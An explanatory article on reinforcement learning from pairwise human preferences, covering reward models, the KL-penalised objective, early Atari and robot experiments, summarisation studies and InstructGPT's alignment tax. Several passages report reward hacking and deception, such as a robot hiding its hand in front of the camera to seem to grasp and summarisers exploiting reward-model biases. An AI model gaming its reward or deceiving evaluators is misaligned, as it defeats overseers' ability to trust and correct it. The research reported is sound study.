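# Reinforcement learning from pairwise human preferences: what it improved and what it left unchanged

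## How the method works and what is claimed about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that this model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind extended the method to deep neural networks in 2017, using it to train them to play video games and control simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all trained with some version of it. Human comparisons are still part of the work in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that crowd workers do for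 the company.

There is little doubt that people prefer the resulting models. Whether the training also makes a model better at solving problems, such as evaluating a hard integral or writing a working program, depends on the details of the procedure.

The procedure starts from a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A base model given a question may answer it or may continue with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

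Supervised fine-tuning narrows that gap by continuing the training on a smaller set of example answers, usually written by people, which the model learns to imitate. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that this training does not distinguish an important error, such as a made-up fact, from an unimportant one, such as the choice between two synonyms. The model also learns to imitate the poor examples in the set along with the good ones.

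Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it examples to copy. The model produces an output, a source of reward gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model in this role is usually called the policy, a probability distribution over the possible outputs for each prompt.

### The three steps

The method normally starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. First, the model writes several answers to each prompt and people say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

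The second step is to train the reward model, which is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number for a whole answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Training on the comparisons adjusts the model until its numbers predict people's choices as well as they can.

In the third step, the policy generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. The team can then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and repeat the process.

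The method uses a second model to save human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explain that a person could in principle give every reward, but that this would take far too much of their time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The drawback is that the policy trains on the second model's predictions of human judgement.

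### From picks to a score

To turn picks into scores, the method borrows a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A scores one point higher, then σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so A wins about 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other.

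The reward model's training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, follows from this:

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that won the comparison, y_l the answer that lost, r(x, y) the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, E an average over all the comparisons, and log the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, the loss on that pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. With equal scores it is 0.69, and with the loser one point ahead it is 1.31. Training raises the scores of winners and lowers those of losers, most strongly where the reward model has the order wrong.

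The formula uses only the differences between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. So no particular score means that an answer is correct. If a labeller ranks ten wrong answers to a maths problem, the least bad one will rank first. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

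People's choices also don't fit the formula exactly. On the InstructGPT project, labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (This matches the 73% above only by coincidence. Two people who each pick A with probability 0.73 agree only about 61% of the time.) Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the choices of others with 69.6% accuracy. The plain formula implies that mistakes vanish once the gap between scores is large enough, but real people go on making them, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In a 2026 lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert raises the deeper objection that preferences drift over time, depend on framing, and can be circular. If somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of single scores can reproduce those preferences.

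### What the policy trains for

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it could wander off into strange text that the reward model happens to rate well. The standard objective therefore charges it for moving away from where it started. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and the policy's answers y. In the second, π_ref is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to answer y for prompt x. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. The number β sets the size of the penalty for diverging from the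 starting model. If the policy makes an answer ten times as likely as the starting model did, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 that answer loses 0.23 points of reward.

Stiennon and colleagues say this KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. They say it also keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

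In theory, the objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues set out. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, the starting model might give two possible answers to a prompt probabilities of 20% and 80%. If the reward model scores the less likely answer one point higher and β is 0.5, that answer's odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises from 20% to 65%.

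Real training only approximates that solution, but the solution is a good guide to what the method does. The method shifts probability among answers that the starting model could already give, and an answer that starts with almost no probability stays rare unless its reward is very large. The same formula applies whether r is a prediction of what people will like, which moves probability towards likeable answers, or a verifiable reward, which comes from checking the result and moves probability towards answers that pass the check.

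Rafailov and colleagues also used the solution to drop the reward model. The best policy and the reward determine each other, up to that amount which depends only on the prompt, so they could rewrite the reward-model loss in terms of the policy's probabilities and train the policy directly on the pairs. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). "Preference training" covers both DPO and training with a reward model.

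### Why people compare and do not grade

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to be consistent in comparisons than in absolute scores, although a comparison gives only a single bit and a mark out of ten looks more informative. Different people use the same scale differently, and one person's marks drift over an afternoon. Judging an attempt also takes less skill than performing the task. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but most can see which of two attempts is closer to one.

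Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, directly tested numerical answers against pairwise comparisons. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Some people gave numbers and the rest compared items in pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, based on which of two items had received the higher number, and counted errors. For two tasks without a true answer, they counted disagreements instead.

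On all seven tasks, people made fewer errors and took less time when they compared items than when they gave numbers. For distances between cities, people who compared were wrong 17% of the time, with a median time of 84 seconds, while people who gave numbers were wrong 46% of the time, with a median of 305 seconds. For advertising taglines, the error rates were close, at 29% for comparing and 31% for giving numbers. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that comparing is the better choice only when its error is low enough, because each comparison carries so little information.

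In one of the seven tasks, people had to say which of two paragraphs contained more misspelled words. Even those who compared the paragraphs directly were wrong 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The error was only 6% for judging the size of a circle, which takes a glance, whereas finding spelling mistakes takes careful checking. This was a single small experiment with anonymous workers, but it suggests that a comparison is only as good as the judge's ability to see the difference. That matters for the later argument about problem-solving, because the difference between two long proofs or programs may be one line.

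### Two things to measure

The natural measure for preference training is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's output to an alternative. Stiennon and colleagues counted how often people preferred a model's summary to a human-written one, and Ouyang and colleagues counted how often labellers preferred a model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. A win rate of 50% means that judges preferred each side equally often. A model's win rate can change with the alternative it is compared against, the prompts and the judges.

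Problem-solving performance is the share of tasks a model gets right, counting only tasks whose answers can be checked. Programs can be checked by running them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each and counted a problem as solved only if the model's code passed every test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

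To estimate pass@k on a problem, Chen and colleagues drew n attempts (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k attempts contains no correct one. They then averaged over the problems. If 10 of the 200 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 41%.

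A model can solve far more problems with many attempts than with one. Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, so a user who saw only one answer would miss much of what it could do. Picking out a correct attempt is also hard without the tests. Codex-S, a further-trained version, solved 37.7% with one attempt. With a hundred attempts, it solved 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the tests to pick an attempt, and 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability per token.

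Training that shifts probability towards correct answers the model already occasionally gives will raise pass@1, but it may leave pass@100 unchanged or even lower it. Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling is more random for a hundred attempts than for one, because variety helps when only one attempt has to be right. Training that makes a model's answers more alike removes some of that variety.

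Win rate can even rise with no improvement in problem-solving. For example, a model might get 40 of 100 maths problems right both before and after preference training, but after training it shows its working, defines its symbols and states the result clearly. Judges who do not check the algebra might well prefer the new version on 70 of the 100 problems. Judges who do check will also reward correctness, so win rate and accuracy should then rise together. Win rate also depends on the choice of prompts. In the InstructGPT project, about 57% of the prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification and question answering, so a model could raise its win rate a great deal without solving any more problems.

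### The claim

In May 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, asked Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, what he meant by a good feedback loop. Douglas said that human feedback, typically pairwise, brought models' outputs closer and closer to what people wanted. But this "doesn't necessarily improve their performance at any difficulty or problem domain", because, he said, people are "quite bad judges of what a better answer is". He gave a bias towards length as an example. He said a model needs a truer signal of whether it was right, such as the known answer to a maths problem or a set of tests for a program, but added that models find ways to cheat on those as well.

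Douglas made this remark in conversation and gave no figures. He is well placed to know, but he also works on the approach he was recommending. He claimed that people got more of what they wanted, that this gain need not carry over to solving problems, and that poor human judgement is the reason. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others.

Douglas said that preference training does "not necessarily" improve problem-solving, which is a weaker claim than that it never does. One clean counterexample would disprove the stronger claim, but a benchmark on which preference training raised scores would not prove Douglas wrong. Disproving his claim would require showing that problem-solving improves reliably, across subjects and levels of difficulty, whenever people come to prefer the outputs.

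Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, presented a related idea with a different explanation. It suggested thinking of the training as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. It argued that the procedure had little capacity to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. Douglas used a similar argument elsewhere in the interview, calling the amount of computation a decent proxy for how much new knowledge or capability training adds.

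If the obstacle is too little preference training, more of it should in time bring new abilities. But if the obstacle is the judges, more training will mostly produce answers that suit them better, and only better judging will help.

These explanations can be told apart because pairwise comparisons do not have to come from human preferences. Lambert notes that in mathematics the pairs can be built automatically, with a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. The loss and the training objective stay the same. If problem-solving improves with these pairs but not with the same number of pairs judged by humans, the cause is the human judging rather than the pairwise format or the amount of training.

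## 2017 to 2020: comparisons train game players, simulated robots and summarisers

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested learning from pairwise comparisons on simulated robots and Atari video games. These tasks have a built-in score, such as the distance a robot covers or the points a player wins. The researchers hid the score from the policy during training, then used it to check what the policy had learned. In some runs, people compared pairs of clips, while in others a program did so by looking up which clip had earned the higher score. The researchers also trained policies directly on the score as a baseline.

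Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. For the Atari games, they also played the game for five minutes. They watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and picked the one in which better things happened. They usually took three to five seconds to choose, and could also say that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't tell. The policy kept training against the reward model while they did this, so people judged less than 1% of its behaviour.

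### Robots and Atari games

On eight robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, policies trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the score. With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to a reward, which made the task easier to learn. Depending on the task, people's comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient.

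The seven Atari games were harder. Policies came close to the standard in BeamRider and Pong after training on 3,300 of the program's comparisons. In Breakout and Space Invaders, policies trained on the program's comparisons improved a lot but never reached the standard. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, which usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on people's comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing.

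In Enduro, a racing game, a policy trained on contractors' comparisons beat one that the researchers trained on the game's score with the same algorithm. A policy that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the score, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. However, each result with real people comes from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

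Comparisons could also teach behaviours for which no score existed. The one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nine Atari games. Its policies first imitated recordings of an expert game tester and then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, without access to the games' own rewards. A program made most of the comparisons. This training beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and gave superhuman results in Pong and Enduro, where a perfect copy of the expert would only have matched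 the expert. The human standard was low in those two games, though. The expert lost at Pong by an average of eight points, while the trained policy won by 19.

In other games, the policy scored far below the expert. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it scored about 500, while the expert averaged about 74,000 and a policy trained on the true score reached 12,400. One reason is that a comparison doesn't record whether the better clip earned one extra point or a hundred. Collecting divers and bringing them to the surface is worth much more than shooting enemies, but the comparisons didn't capture how much more, and the policy never learned to surface.

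### Loopholes and labelling mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new policies from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies learned to exploit errors in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. Reward hacking did not persist when comparisons continued during training, because the annotator could mark the new behaviour as bad once it appeared in the clips. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they collected all the comparisons at the start. Their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going endlessly.

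The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to the program's comparisons at similar rates, performance dropped only slightly in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

People also consistently rewarded the wrong things. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the policy became passive. In all three games, policies trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than those trained on the same number from the program. They did better only in Beamrider, and in most of the other games there was little difference. Because the format and number of pairs were held constant, this is a small version of the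 test described earlier, and in three games human judgement held the policy back.

### Why comparisons raised scores here

Still, both projects show that training on comparisons can improve performance on tasks with a checkable result. It helped that viewers could see which clip was going better. For one of the walking robots, their instructions were to look first at whether its centre was moving to the right. Christiano and colleagues also changed the robot tasks by removing the standard score's penalty for using large forces at the joints, because viewers can't see forces.

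The method can teach deception when the camera hides something that matters. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, a post about the 2017 work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge, and the comparisons could then teach the robot to grasp the object.

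The policies also had much to learn. Christiano and colleagues started with random networks, and a robot that flails on the floor has so much room to improve that even a crude preference for moving right is useful. Ibarz and colleagues first trained their policies to imitate the expert, but imitation alone left most of them playing badly.

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without the expert's recordings produced no progress. These games need long sequences of correct moves before anything good happens, and random play rarely finds them. People can only reward good behaviour after the policy has produced some, and the KL-penalised objective places the same limit on language models.

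A language model, by contrast, already writes fluent sentences at the start, so a labeller has to choose between two texts that may both look competent. The important difference may be a false statement, which the labeller can find only by checking the original text.

### Summaries that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labellers picked the best of four outputs at a time, which spared them rereading the prompt for each comparison. The simpler tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a happier or a more vividly descriptive way. People preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices made little difference. The happiness task suited the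 method well because readers can tell almost at once whether a sentence is cheerful.

The other tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, for which Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 choices. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. These figures worried the researchers, who examined the summaries and found that the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. It chose which sentences to copy and skipped greetings and other preamble, but labellers slightly preferred summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of the text.

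Copying helps keep summaries accurate, because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. The supervised model paraphrased, and often mixed up names or merged sentences wrongly. The researchers had instructed the labellers to penalise false statements but had not mentioned copying.

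Accuracy does not explain why labellers so often preferred copied sentences to a human-written summary. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. They suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying, because that is very quick to do. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labellers about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

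Conscientious rating does not guarantee success either. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an outside experimenter's attempt to use the same code to compose tunes, which he or she rated personally. After about 7,400 ratings, the trained model's tunes won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons (44%). The experimenter suspected there were too few ratings and found the reward model easy to fool.

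### Summaries that people preferred to human-written ones

Stiennon and colleagues tried again in 2020 with larger models and supervised the labelling much more closely. They trained the labellers, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did worst. Before reading a post, each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the original. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, or about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. Much of the disagreement therefore arose because summaries are hard to judge quickly and alone.

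The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised fine-tuning. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length. Labellers gave full marks to 45% of that model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

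This time the model's advantage did not come from copying, since its summaries shared slightly less wording with the posts than the supervised model's did. It also summarised news articles well without any training on news. Labellers gave its news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7. A model of the same size trained on human-written news summaries averaged 5.40, with summaries nearly twice as long.

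Labellers again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, so Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 comparisons in which the labeller had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. Some of the 2019 judgments that had looked careless may have been fair, because the human-written summaries were poor.

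One weakness of the win rates is that the people who judged the final summaries came from the same workforce that had supplied the training comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had called this "perilous" in their own experiment, since a model may learn the quirks of its judges. Stiennon and colleagues partly address this concern by reporting that, in their final evaluations, the researchers agreed with labellers about 73% of the time, as often as the labellers agreed with one another. But the experiment measured only the quality of summaries, so it doesn't show whether the training improved problem-solving.

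The comparisons also seem to have become less informative as the model improved, because the remaining differences between summaries were harder to see or mattered less. When both summaries came from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, two labellers agreed on the better one 71% of the time. When both came from the model trained on comparisons, they agreed only 60% of the time, plus or minus about six points.

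### Training harder against the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of optimising a policy too strongly against the reward model. They trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries, but with more training labellers liked them less, even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

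An overoptimised policy summarised a post from a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continues with a string of question marks and ends with a rude plea for help. The policy's other summaries follow almost the same pattern, whatever the post is about. The policy had reached a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting model, while the study's two final models stayed at 14 and 18.

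The pleas for help probably came from a flaw in the reward model. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships, and many of those asked for advice, so a good summary often ended with a question. Stiennon and colleagues tried adding "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher 66% of the time. Under a weak KL penalty, a policy can exploit this bias until its summaries contain little besides pleas for help.

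The same problem occurs with targets that aren't learned from human preferences. The researchers also selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward model, and at a much lower level. The learned reward was therefore a better target for summaries than ROUGE, but only up to a point, which researchers measured more precisely between 2022 and 2024.

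### Correcting single words

Comparing whole texts seems an awkward way to correct one word. Suppose a summary is good except that it says "landlord" instead of "tenant". A labeller who rejects it provides one bit of information about the entire summary. The reward model has to identify the wrong word, and reinforcement learning then has to turn a single score for the summary into changes in the probabilities of individual words. It would seem simpler to let the labeller mark the wrong word and train the model to make it less likely in that place. Language models already learn by adjusting the probability of one token at a time, and this approach would avoid reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation and is often unstable.

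Ibarz and colleagues estimated that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per hour of human work. One of the researchers had already suggested richer kinds of feedback, such as using language or pointing to the parts of the screen that showed good behaviour, according to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

But the 2020 results show that a reward model can learn about single words from judgements of whole texts. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, as in the landlord example, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

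In one edit, a labeller changed "loved" to "liked" in a sentence about what a girl had told the writer, and the reward model's score rose by 0.82. Under the formula that links scores to choices, a rise of that size predicts that people would prefer the new version about 69% of the time. For a post about a friend smashing the writer's phone, a labeller corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", but the reward model wrongly lowered the score by 0.64. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the larger reward model favoured the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

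Marking words would not help with every fault, either. Of the qualities that labellers rated separately, coverage, or how much of the post's important information the summary includes, improved most. A summary that leaves out why somebody is asking for advice may contain no wrong word to mark, but a labeller comparing it with a fuller summary can easily see which is better.

The objection still has some force because Stiennon and colleagues did not try marking words, so their results can't show which method would fix local errors with less effort. They also did not compare their model with one trained on good example summaries written in the same amount of labelling time, which they considered too expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning for the larger model alone took about 320 GPU-days, or one specialised processor running for most of a year. The summaries were also shorter than 48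 tokens, which made one wrong word much easier to spot than one wrong line in a long proof or program. OpenAI still used judgements of whole answers when it moved from summaries to general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022.

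## 2022: assistants that people preferred, and their test scores

Labellers on the summarisation project could check each summary against a short post, but InstructGPT had to respond to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, including requests for career advice, rap lyrics about a news article and stories about bears. Ouyang and colleagues trained it in three sizes, starting from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

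### The data for each stage

For the supervised stage, the 40 or so contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, because customers of plain GPT-3 rarely gave it direct instructions. The answers were usually short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

The reward model learned from the contractors' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, 80% of which came from customers. The reinforcement learning stage trained the policy on about 31,000 customer prompts, with roughly eight passes through the set.

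Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of all three sizes. They found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so they trained their largest policy with a reward model about a thirtieth of its size.

The contractors had passed a screening test that covered spotting sensitive content, answering delicate prompts and ranking responses as the researchers did. It did not cover whether they could follow a proof or read a program. The researchers hired a second group without the test and kept its labels out of the training data. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with about 73% for the first group. The reward models predicted unfamiliar labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy and did only slightly better, at 72.4%, on the labellers they had trained on. They therefore predicted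 a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would.

### How much people preferred the result

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus three points. GPT-3 does better with a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the one that got the highest score from the reward model. InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 with this prompt. The second group of labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it.

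Part of the gain came from the supervised stage, before any comparisons were used. InstructGPT beat a model of the same size with only supervised fine-tuning 73.4% of the time, which is the best measure of what the comparisons added. Under the formula that links scores to choices, this win rate corresponds to a gap of about one point, while the 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to about 1.7 points. By this estimate, the preference stage accounts for a little more than half of the total gain.

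The estimate is rough. By the same formula, few-shot GPT-3 should be slightly better than the supervised model, but labellers rated few-shot GPT-3 lower. The supervised model also went through its example answers 16 times, while the model that reinforcement learning started from went through them only twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

InstructGPT's answers were also more accurate by some measures. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the given text, GPT-3's answers included made-up information 41% of the time, compared with 21% for InstructGPT.

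The preference stage greatly improved automatically graded results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite popular but false answers. In the basic version of the test, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, the supervised model 27% and InstructGPT 69%. The supervised model's answers were true 52% of the time, but about half of those were uninformative. When people did the grading, Ouyang and colleagues described the improvement as small but significant. Preference training therefore helped on this test, even though its answers are checkable. The labellers had been told to consider truthfulness, and an ordinary reader can often recognise a popular myth.

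The smallest InstructGPT gives the clearest evidence that people can prefer a model that is worse at solving problems. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the full GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters, but GPT-3 did far better on the benchmarks. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 35 on DROP, a test that involves counting and comparing figures in a paragraph, while the small InstructGPT scored 24. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a passage, GPT-3 was right 79% of the time and the small InstructGPT 56%.

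### The alignment tax

Preference training also lowered some of the scores that GPT-3 had reached, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. OpenAI considered this a practical danger, because developers are less likely to adopt a safety technique if it makes models worse at tasks people care about. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with a few examples in each prompt:

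| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Preference training (PPO) | PPO with pretraining updates (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a paragraph) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing figures) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
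| RTE (whether a claim follows from a text) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The HellaSwag and RTE scores are percentages of correct answers. SQuAD and DROP use F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the expected one. The translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

Compared with GPT-3, the model with plain preference training scored 18 points lower on SQuAD, 13 lower on translation and 7 lower on DROP. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) instead measures the drop from the instruction-tuned model, which isolates the effect of the preference stage. By that measure, InstructGPT's preference stage lowered scores by 14 points on SQuAD and about 8 each on DROP and translation. It did not lower the HellaSwag score, which had fallen in the supervised stage. RTE scores rose throughout training, mostly in the supervised stage,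 but the test has only 277 questions.

To reduce the tax, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the policy on GPT-3's original data during reinforcement learning. They call this variant PPO-ptx, and it is the version they named InstructGPT. Its objective has one more term than the standard one:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, π(z) is the probability that the policy assigns to it, and γ, set to 27.8, is the weight of the new term. Each update pushes the policy towards high-reward answers and towards predicting ordinary text well. The policy trained on eight passages for every answer it wrote, which doubled the training time.

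With examples in the prompt, these updates restored the whole SQuAD score and about three quarters of what the model had lost on DROP and translation. Its HellaSwag score ended three points above GPT-3's. The recovery was less complete without examples, with InstructGPT scoring 59.9 on SQuAD compared with GPT-3's 64.3.

Ouyang and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model: a stronger KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to its starting model. They raised β to 100 times its usual value, but the SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered and the reward dropped sharply. The scores probably didn't recover fully because the penalty covers only the policy's answers to customers' prompts. It doesn't directly restrain how the model handles other text, such as a French sentence or a paragraph of census figures.

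Labellers liked the models with and without the pretraining updates about equally, even though one scored 52 on SQuAD and the other 70.

Still, a model's score can fall without the model losing any ability. For example, the expected answer to a DROP question about the second largest age group in a city is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is right, but its F1 is about 50% because six of its nine words are not in the expected answer. An assistant that has learned to answer in full sentences would lose points this way on every question.

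The DROP results suggest that something like this happened in the supervised stage. Without examples in the prompt, the supervised model scored only 15.8, compared with GPT-3's 27.5. With four example passages and their questions, it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3. Four passages are hardly enough to teach a model to compare numbers, but they can show it what an answer should look like. The model after plain preference training still scored only 27.8 with the same examples, so either it had lost more of the underlying ability or the examples did less to change how it answered.

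### What customers asked for

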